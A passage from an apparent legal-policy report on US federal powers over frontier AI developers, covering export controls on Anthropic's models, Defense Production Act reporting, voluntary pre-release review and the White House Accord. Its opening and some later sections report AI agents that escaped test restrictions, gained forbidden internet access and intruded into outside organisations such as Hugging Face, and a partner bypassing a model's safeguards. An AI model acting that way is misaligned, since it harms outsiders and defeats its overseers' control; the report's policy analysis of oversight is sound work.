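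None of the organisations that the agents entered appears to have sued, and no settlement has been announced. Florida pleaded negligence against OpenAI (PPC Land, 2026), but its complaint predates the Hugging Face attack and concerns ChatGPT. Victims may prefer cooperation to litigation. OpenAI, for example, gave Hugging Face access to its models without the safety filters that had hampered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack.

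### Whether an agency could have acted beforehand

OpenAI first noticed forbidden internet access internally about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. No federal agency is known to have been aware of the problem during that time. The FBI can investigate a suspected crime before anyone is hurt, but an agent breaking restrictions on a company's own network would not obviously have been a crime. The FTC could have demanded records, as it did in October, if it had known what to ask for.

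Even a well-informed agency would have struggled to find an order it had the power to give. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not set standards for test environments or let the Justice Department approve a test in advance. Courts in negligence cases mostly award money for past losses. The prospect of paying damages may well make a developer more careful, but the developer decides how much care is enough, and it may underestimate a risk it has not yet seen. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and OpenAI shut down the research model on 25 July. Both acted voluntarily, after their models had harmed outsiders.

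A duty to report near misses might have brought in an agency sooner. It would have to cover tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would exclude them from its reporting duty. A reportable event would also have to be defined carefully, because the staff who saw the June alert did not think it serious enough to stop the run. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, Australia plans to require immediate reports of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and to give a new regulator power over safety controls during development. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of intrusions by their agents. A rule limited to intrusions would not cover agents that escape without breaking into anything, as OpenAI's did in May.

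## Export controls on access by foreign employees

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered the company's foreign staff, including those working in the United States. It appears to have restricted a frontier developer's internal operations more than any other federal order under an existing statute. Commerce used export controls, which apply even without a sale and have for decades restricted what colleagues in American laboratories may show each other.

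### How sharing technology in California becomes an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include sending an item out of the country in any manner and "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing source code to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

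In this definition, a company "releases" technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in an oral or written exchange (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 734.15 Release*, 2016). A developer can therefore release a model's technology to a foreign employee long before anyone outside the company has access to the model. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies the rule on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Someone who learns how to build a technology can take that knowledge home without shipping anything.

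Suppose a developer in San Francisco wants to give an Indian engineer on a work visa access to the weights of an unreleased model. Whether the developer needs an export licence depends on four questions.

1. Is she a foreign person? Yes. She would not be if she were a US citizen, a permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a refugee.
2. Do the regulations cover the weights? Almost certainly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes all items in the United States, whether or not anyone sells them. It leaves out published information and the results of "fundamental research", which researchers ordinarily share with the public, but a developer that keeps its weights secret can use neither exclusion.
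3. Will she receive technology or source code? Probably, if she can inspect or copy the weights.
4. Does anything require a licence for this item and this country? Coverage alone does not. A requirement can arise because the item is on the Commerce Control List, because the company knows of a forbidden use or user, or because BIS has told the company that it needs a licence.

For a frontier model, the answer to the fourth question was normally no until June 2026. BIS can change that answer immediately with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce does not publish the letters, and they often come before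 a public rule. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received one in 2025. The letters are binding, and a wilful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control some models with a general rule. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, put the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the Commerce Control List under the number 4E091, unless the developer had published them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the rule exempted open weights because nobody can contain a model once it is public.

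Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Commentators still disagree about the rule's status. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference could matter because Commerce can start enforcing an existing rule faster than it can write a new one. But the rule controlled weights, so Commerce would have needed a broader control to stop people from using a model without obtaining its weights.

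### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. According to National Law Review, Fable 5 has safeguards that make it suitable for general use, and Anthropic lifted some of them for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order came.

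Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company must apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, expressly including deemed exports. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard and based on a copy of the letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction but threatened criminal and civil penalties.

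The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. The order left Americans free to use them, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown it could get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something like a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public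 models could also find, and that it had seen no written evidence of anything worse. Neither side published enough for outsiders to decide between the two accounts, and the procedure did not require Commerce to publish anything.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. As Reddie quotes it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, "or to Anthropic's foreign national employees". Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not cover Fable 5. Formally, then, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the consumer version. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

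Commerce also got a commitment that its first letter had not asked for. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. No export rule clearly lets Commerce decide when a company may offer a model to Americans, but a company that has just lost its two best products may agree to things the agency could not have ordered.

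### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers, and a user sends a prompt and gets an answer. The legality of the order therefore depends heavily on whether that exchange releases technology.

After *Loper Bright*, Commerce's long and consistent practice counts against its new reading. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which customers could use cloud software remotely without an export taking place. The same distinction applies to physical equipment. According to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance for researchers, *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled machine without a licence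 but may need one to receive the technology behind it.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. Critics of the order treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about existing powers. But the advisory opinions are imperfect evidence too, because under the regulations companies should not rely on them as determinations of what the rules cover.

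Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the government's general case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This explains why Commerce might want the power, but it does not show that prompting a model and receiving an answer counts as a release of technology.

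Some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein thinks an answer from Fable 5 explaining to a foreign user how to build a controlled cyberattack tool might well qualify. But most answers are not controlled technology, and the letter restricted the whole model. Commerce would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

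Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. An engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary employee who asks the model a few dozen questions a day, but less so for a customer who sends millions.

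The government's position is much stronger for the people who build the model. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein agree that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. A developer could still object that weights are closer to object code, or that Commerce has never named the other item that the weights are needed to develop or use. But BIS put weights under a technology classification when it listed them in 2025. Training code is an easier case because it is source code, which the definition mentions by name.

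| Person in the United States | What the person receives | Is it a release in the export sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer who writes training programs | Source code | Yes |
| Foreign engineer who can copy the weights | The model itself | Probably |
| Foreign tester who probes for weapons knowledge | Answers, some possibly sensitive | Only if an answer reveals controlled technology |
| Foreign employee who uses the model for office work | Ordinary answers | Probably not |
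| US citizen or permanent resident in any of these jobs | Any of the above | No |

Export law applies more clearly to a developer's technical staff than to the developer's customers. Public argument in June was mostly about customers, who lost a product they were paying for. If Commerce had limited its letter to weights and source code, the order would have been easier to defend in court and would have affected almost no one but employees and contractors.

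### Whether the cited provisions fit

Even if giving someone access is an export, Commerce needs a provision that lets it require a licence. The letter cited two.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Those words plainly authorise Commerce to send a letter to a single company. That helps Commerce against the major questions doctrine, though the doctrine could still matter to the claim that using software is an export.

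The words just before this pose a difficulty. They let the Secretary control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets up a process that involves several departments and requires a public comment period. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process. There is no public sign that he had. Commerce did ask for comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. A government lawyer might argue that this was enough, but listing broad candidates is very different from identifying two models that did not yet exist.

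Section 4817 also forbids the Secretary to use this power on anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review treats that protection as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack, but section 4817 incorporates it by cross-reference. Whether a model or its answers are informational materials is an open question. If a court held that they are, the Secretary could not base the order on this power.

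The letter's other basis was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS wrote this control in 2021 after Congress told the president to control support for foreign military intelligence services (BIS, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, 2021). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give Commerce some factual basis for finding such a risk.

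Section 744.22(b) does not explain a licence requirement that covers every foreigner. The letter did not suggest, for example, that a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's headquarters was likely to pass the model to a Russian intelligence officer. The order did not restrict Americans, though a hostile intelligence service might also recruit an American or steal an American's password. Lutnick could argue that such a service might recruit anybody, but that would not explain why the order covered only foreigners.

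The choice of section 744.22 also made a licence hard to get, because BIS reviews applications under that section with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a sale to the Russian military, but here it meant Anthropic would have had to persuade officials to make an exception before its foreign engineers could go back to work on the models.

The order was probably unlawful as written, at least for ordinary use by people with no link to the listed countries. A narrower order, limited to weights and source code and aimed at a particular risk of diversion, would have had a fair chance of being lawful.

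### The Legion lawsuit

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". The complaint alleged that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the models were informational materials.

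The case would have been hard to win quickly. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. A judge cannot set the order aside just because it seems unwise or badly explained.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, so its suit ended without a ruling. Anthropic had not sued over the order. No court is known to have ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, which leaves Commerce free to make the same claim again.

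HSF Kramer suggests that companies may get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing. That is sensible advice for one company, and Anthropic had its models back in 18 days. But it also allows legally doubtful orders to succeed repeatedly, because each developer gains more from a quick settlement than from a precedent that would also benefit its competitors.

### What a nationality rule leaves out

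An export order can stop a foreign safety researcher from examining a model without restricting an American colleague who intends to steal it. Delaney and colleagues worry about insider abuse and sabotage, risks that do not depend on an employee's nationality. A developer whose staff were all US citizens or permanent residents could train and use even the most dangerous model without making a deemed export.

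The rule also does not address what the model does. The engineers who started the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face would have needed no export licence if they were American, and an order like the one in June would not have required them to isolate their machines. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could temporarily make things worse by locking out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. In the longer term, he thinks American companies would find it very hard to recruit foreign talent.

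Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that officials had considered going further and barring foreign employees from frontier models generally, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. The article argues for vetting people according to the sensitivity of their work instead. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter had already directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer companies help with security, including vetting. Vetting would at least assess whether a particular person was a risk, but companies can decline the help.

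### Whether Commerce could act during training

The June order came after the model's public release, but the definitions do not require public release. Partly trained weights on a server in Texas are already an item in the United States. The people running the training routinely handle source code and weights, so the strongest version of the government's argument applies to them. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have claimed an exception for software that is already widely available. A developer could not claim that exception for a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

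Commerce would have more trouble justifying the letter, because section 744.22(b) requires an unacceptable risk of diversion, and there may be little evidence of what a model could do for a foreign intelligence service before anyone has tested it. Officials could point to the previous model's abilities or to an attempt to steal its weights. They would also have to describe the item precisely enough for the company to know which files and staff the letter covered.

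The effect would differ from that of the June shutdown. Employers must verify that their staff may work in the United States, so a developer can identify its foreign engineers far more easily than it can sort millions of customers by nationality. It could revoke those engineers' access the same day and let everyone else keep working. Whether the training run then stopped would depend on how many of the people who understood it still had access.

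Licences could give Commerce more influence than the ban itself. When BIS approves a deemed export, it often attaches conditions, such as a plan for keeping the technology secure. It might let foreign engineers work on a training run only if the developer kept the weights on an isolated network and logged every access. These measures would also protect against American insiders. But the developer could avoid the conditions by keeping foreign staff off the project, and BIS would find it hard to defend a condition unrelated to the foreign employees' access.

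Some testing may need a licence even if no letter arrives. Homeland Security News Wire gives the example of a pre-release evaluation in which staff ask a model about cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If the model gives a foreign tester unpublished information that is already on the control list for her country, the developer may have made a deemed export by running the test. The developer can't know beforehand whether this will happen, because the purpose of the test is to find out what the model will output. A cautious company might assign such work to citizens and permanent residents, but that would not make the model safer.

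Commerce could also write a rule that applies to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category in the control list, known as 0Y521, once officials have worked out which technical features concern them. A published threshold would be fairer than a letter, and foreign engineers would know whether the controls applied to them. The House members asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other companies. Commerce keeps such letters confidential, so it could issue an order about a model still in training without the public knowing.

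To issue such an order, by letter or by rule, Commerce would need to know what a developer was training. In June, the government had seen the models before launch and then heard about the flaw from a company that used them. It might not get such warning about a training run, because the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

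## Compelled reports on training and voluntary review before release

For about a year from January 2024, the Commerce Department required companies to report on their largest models during training, whether or not they planned to sell them. President Biden had ordered this under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct parts of American industry toward national defence. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Since June 2026, the government has asked developers to show it their models voluntarily.

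### What section 705 lets the president demand

Section 705 of the Act deals only with information. It entitles the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government can't publish what it learns unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.

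None of this depends on a product, a sale or a consumer. The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate" for administering or enforcing the Act. Those purposes expressly include studying whether American industry can support the national defence. Before demanding information, the government must also define the scope of its inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data.

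Congress has repeatedly expanded the Act's definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that could break into a power company's control systems plausibly falls within that definition.

Presidents have delegated their section 705 authority to Commerce. BIS, the Commerce bureau that also runs export controls, uses it mainly to survey industries that matter to defence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, BIS finished an assessment of communications technology supply chains in February 2022, and had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. In November 2026, BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for the military. Newsroom America lists that survey under the Defense Production Act.

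### Executive Order 14110 and the reports on training

An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't impose a duty on a private company unless a statute gives the president that power. Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, therefore invoked the Defense Production Act. It didn't name a provision, but the Institute for Law & AI infers from the order's wording and the Commerce Department's later statements that it relied mainly on section 705.

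The order told Commerce to collect reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These were large, broadly trained models that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice design a biological weapon, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Companies had to report on three subjects:

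- their training, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they had.

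Commerce announced on social media in late January 2024 that reporting had begun. It published few details, so outsiders could not tell how many companies had reported or how much they had disclosed.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have put the reporting on a regular schedule.

| Part of the proposed rule | What it required |
|---|---|
| Training covered | Any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
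| Computing clusters covered | Clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second |
| Notification | Every quarter, if the company was doing either of these things or planned to within six months |
| Deadlines | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Follow-up | BIS would send questions about training, weights, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer |

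BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The six-month provision is the most unusual part because the government would have learned about a training run before it began. None of the federal consumer, product-safety or hacking laws discussed so far requires such advance notice.

The proposed rule would have been less useful for internal deployment. If it had been in force in 2026, and if training Claude Mythos Preview took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Commerce would have known about the training run early. But the rule did not require companies to report giving a model to staff. Anthropic gave its staff the model on 24 February, and the next reporting deadline would have been 15 April, 50 days later and eight days after the company released the model to its partners. BIS could have asked in follow-up questions how employees were using the company's models,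 but an answer given in early February would have described a model that most employees had not yet used. A better rule would have required companies to report wide internal access within a few days.

Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The revocation did not repeal section 705, so a president could order similar reports again while the Defense Production Act is in force. The Act was in force on 1 December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December.

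Most of the Act expires unless Congress extends it. Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025, and Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse from October to November. A law passed in November extended the Act to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence bill extended it again to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)). Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September 2026 as part of a short-term government funding law, which had passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 2004 of that law moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

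Government funding runs out on the same day. As of 1 December, Congress had not agreed on a new funding measure, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes another short-term measure as almost inevitable. But funding the agencies would not by itself extend the Defense Production Act, because Congress would also have to change the Act's expiry date again.

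The text of section 705 lets the president use it while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from the expiry date. A court might reconcile the two by reading the extra two years as time to investigate compliance with old orders. Starting a new reporting scheme in that period would be risky for Commerce.

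In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve the DPA Modernization Act, which would keep the Defense Production Act in force until 30 September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. Until Congress passes a longer extension, any permanent reporting system under section 705 would depend on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act every few months.

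### Whether section 705 covers reports on AI training

Critics of Biden's order argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI considers this argument legally dubious. It is also a weak objection to reporting, because a company that has to describe its training run can still carry it out. The institute is equally unpersuaded by the argument that AI does not amount to a national emergency, and section 705 does not require one.

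Ball and Frazier (2026) make a more careful version of the objection in *Kicking the Tires*. They describe Title VII of the Act, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions that help administer the Act. The government normally uses the title's information power to find weak points in the supply chains that the country would rely on in a war. A model with little direct connection to a particular defence programme fits that purpose poorly.

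In 2024 Commerce answered this by pointing to the military's growing use of AI. If defence contractors build these models into their products, the government has reason to know who makes them, whether they are reliable and whether a foreign state could steal or tamper with them. This is a good reason to ask about security and computing capacity, but a weaker one to ask whether a chatbot can teach somebody to grow a virus, because that is a danger from the product, not a weakness in its supply. For that question, Commerce could rely on the definition's reference to homeland security.

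Ball and Frazier's argument is strongest against the plan they were writing about, which would make developers submit models for government vetting. Section 705 mentions inspecting a company's "property", which might include a model on its servers. But an agency that ran its own tests on the model for weeks would be doing something quite different from collecting information about an industry. A demand for written reports is much more likely to survive in court.

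### Whether the reports can be permanent

A typical BIS survey describes an industry at a single point in time, but Biden's order required reports indefinitely, which the Institute for Law & AI calls unusual. The memo also notes that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected to peacetime surveys under section 705 because he thought they would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

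The text favours the government. Congress authorised the president to require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and keeping records is an ongoing activity. Bush's remark has no legal force, and it suggests he thought the section permitted such surveys, since he was complaining about the power Congress had given him.

A challenger could still point out, as Chief Justice Roberts did in the tariff case, that no earlier president had used the statute this way. But a quarterly report from 15 companies is a small burden compared with a tariff on most of the country's imports, and section 705 expressly gives the president discretion over what information is necessary. Even a judge who takes the major questions doctrine seriously might therefore conclude that it doesn't apply.

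Commerce could also avoid the dispute by sending a new survey to the same few companies whenever it had a reason to. This would be more work for the agency, but each survey would look like the ones it has conducted for decades.

No court ruled on any of these arguments, because Trump revoked the order before anyone had obtained a decision.

### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and companies have some of this protection. A developer might argue that a mandatory report on its model's dangers forces it to make statements it would not choose to make.

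Courts usually reject such arguments when a regulator wants facts for its own use. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against an investment manager who did not want to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission what shares his firm held. The court considered it important that the information would go to the agency and not to the public. Reports under section 705 would also be confidential if the developer asked.

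Courts can still block a reporting requirement when the reports are confidential. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a state law that required online companies to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the assessments went to officials and not to the public. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions about disputed harms and was pushing them to censor lawful content.

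That decision matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco. Commerce could distinguish it, since a report on a training run does not encourage a company to suppress what its users write. That distinction would be easiest to defend if Commerce asked only for facts, such as how much computation was used, who can copy the weights, and how the model scored on a particular test. A question like "How might your model harm society?" would be much closer to the California law and would probably produce less useful answers.

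### Why Title I is a weaker basis for limiting training

Section 705 lets the government find out about a training run but gives it no power to stop or change one. Title I of the Defense Production Act goes further, authorising the president to make companies prioritise certain contracts over other work and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the government used the priorities power to get face masks and ventilators sooner.

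The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways the government could turn Title I into a partial licensing system. It could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order companies that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of building dangerous models. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the statute and considers it unlikely.

Both methods have practical problems. Allocating new chips has little effect on a developer that already has enough. To order a company to put other work first, the government must have other work for it to do, and a company with spare computers could do that work and train its model at the same time.

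The legal problems are larger. Before using Title I to control a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defence. He must also find that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without causing appreciable hardship in that market. These findings fit a shortage of ventilators, but not a situation in which the government has plenty of AI models and worries that the next one will be dangerous. A lawyer could argue that chips are the scarce material, but a judge might then ask why the order contained so many safety conditions.

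No president has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, which would count against a sudden claim that it covers model training. The objection that the Act is about production is weak against a reporting requirement but strong here, because the government would be using a law meant to secure production to prevent it. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

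The DPA Modernization Act would narrow Title I further by letting the president use its priorities power only in a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government had formally declared. A president who feared a particular training run would have to declare an emergency before using that power.

### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary review

The government next tried to get information with the developers' consent. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a system that would give it early access to frontier models. Ball and Frazier argued that the government had no power to compel this access and did not need that power. The leading developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office within Commerce, test their models voluntarily, and they could agree to allow these tests two or three weeks before each general release.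 Ball and Frazier argued that no company would want to skip the test and then see its model used in a wave of cyberattacks.

Ball and Frazier also wrote that if the tests showed a model was dangerous to critical infrastructure, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could decide that a significant incident was imminent. It could then use a recovery fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weaknesses. This would prepare the model's potential victims without the government needing to regulate the developer.

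Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to HSF Kramer's summary, developers of certain advanced models may give the government access for up to 30 days before public release, so officials can check for cybersecurity and national-security risks. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permit requirements. It calls for benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models", but the government had not published the criteria or procedures by late June.

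The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary. Anthropic had given officials a preview of its new model, and ten days after the order Commerce imposed export controls on the model anyway. The firm still concludes that a company that stays out of the review takes an even greater risk of a sudden order. This is plausible, though the evidence so far is one company's experience.

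Later that month, according to press reports that HSF Kramer cites, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations while officials evaluated security concerns. If the reports are right, the government obtained a delay that Executive Order 14409 gives it no power to impose, without issuing a formal order that a court could review or publishing a reason that outsiders could assess.

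### What a review before release reveals about internal deployment

A staggered release restricts outsiders' access to a model but not its developer's own use of it. GPT-5.6 Sol was in an internal test when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, about two weeks after those reports, so limits on customer access would not have affected it.

Another limitation is that the review can start after a developer's staff have begun using the model. If Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview for a full 30-day review ending on 7 April, officials would have received it on 8 March, when Anthropic's staff had already been using it for 12 days. A developer could offer a model earlier, but an order about release gives it no particular reason to do so. A model that the developer never intends to release, like the research model in the Hugging Face attack, would not enter the review at all.

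Reviewers also examine the model and not the company. Their tests can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but not whether staff have given it access to the company's training code or whether it has ever disabled an employee's monitoring software. Those facts are in the company's permission settings and incident records. Reviewers may even receive the version prepared for customers while employees use one with fewer safeguards.

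The government does learn from a review that the model exists and roughly what it can do, which helps it decide which company to question and what to ask. An official who had seen the test results could ask the developer how its employees were using the model, and the company might well answer.

If the developer refused, Commerce could turn to section 705 while the Act is in force, or the FTC could issue its own compulsory demand. But if voluntary reviews led to subpoenas, developers would have a reason to show officials less next time. Ball and Frazier warn that leaks pose a similar problem, because companies will stop cooperating if they think the government will handle their information carelessly. The government may therefore have to give up limited information from every developer to get detailed information from one.

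### The White House Accord and agreements between developers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals more directly with what happens inside companies. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that the government cannot enforce it in court.

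Internal controls apply whether or not a model has been released, so an auditor who checked them properly would see much that a reviewer of the finished model would miss. The auditor could ask who had access to a model, what it was allowed to do and whether anyone had investigated its failures. How much the government learned would depend on what the companies or their auditors passed on.

The accord might gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely told the public its controls were independently audited could face an FTC deception case like the one against Microsoft over Passport.

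Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a more formal voluntary arrangement. It lets the president approve agreements between companies to help the national defence, and protects participants from antitrust suits over actions they take to carry out those agreements. In June 2026 Trump invoked the section to let weapons makers work together on shortages (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Section 708 is exempt from the Act's expiry date.

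The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI developers could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or agree on how fast to increase the size of training runs. Competitors who made such agreements privately might face an antitrust case for restricting output. Because the companies would choose the terms, an agreement could cover training and internal deployment without anyone having to interpret a statutory definition broadly.

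But a developer can refuse to join, and the others may then be reluctant to slow down. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing before its final product, did not sign the accord.

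## Duties to employees, investors and the government as customer

A developer that never sells a model can still have employees, investors and government contracts, and each of these relationships creates federal duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no product, but it has staff and has raised billions of dollars from investors. Some of these duties can apply from the first day of pretraining because they depend on the company's status, such as being an employer, rather than on its sales.

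### The general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires every employer to keep its workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing, or are likely to cause, "death or serious physical harm to his employees". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses this general duty clause against dangers for which it has no specific standard. It must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. OSHA can prove "likely" more easily than the FTC can under its unfairness test, because courts generally ask how serious the injury would be if an accident happened, not how probable the accident is.

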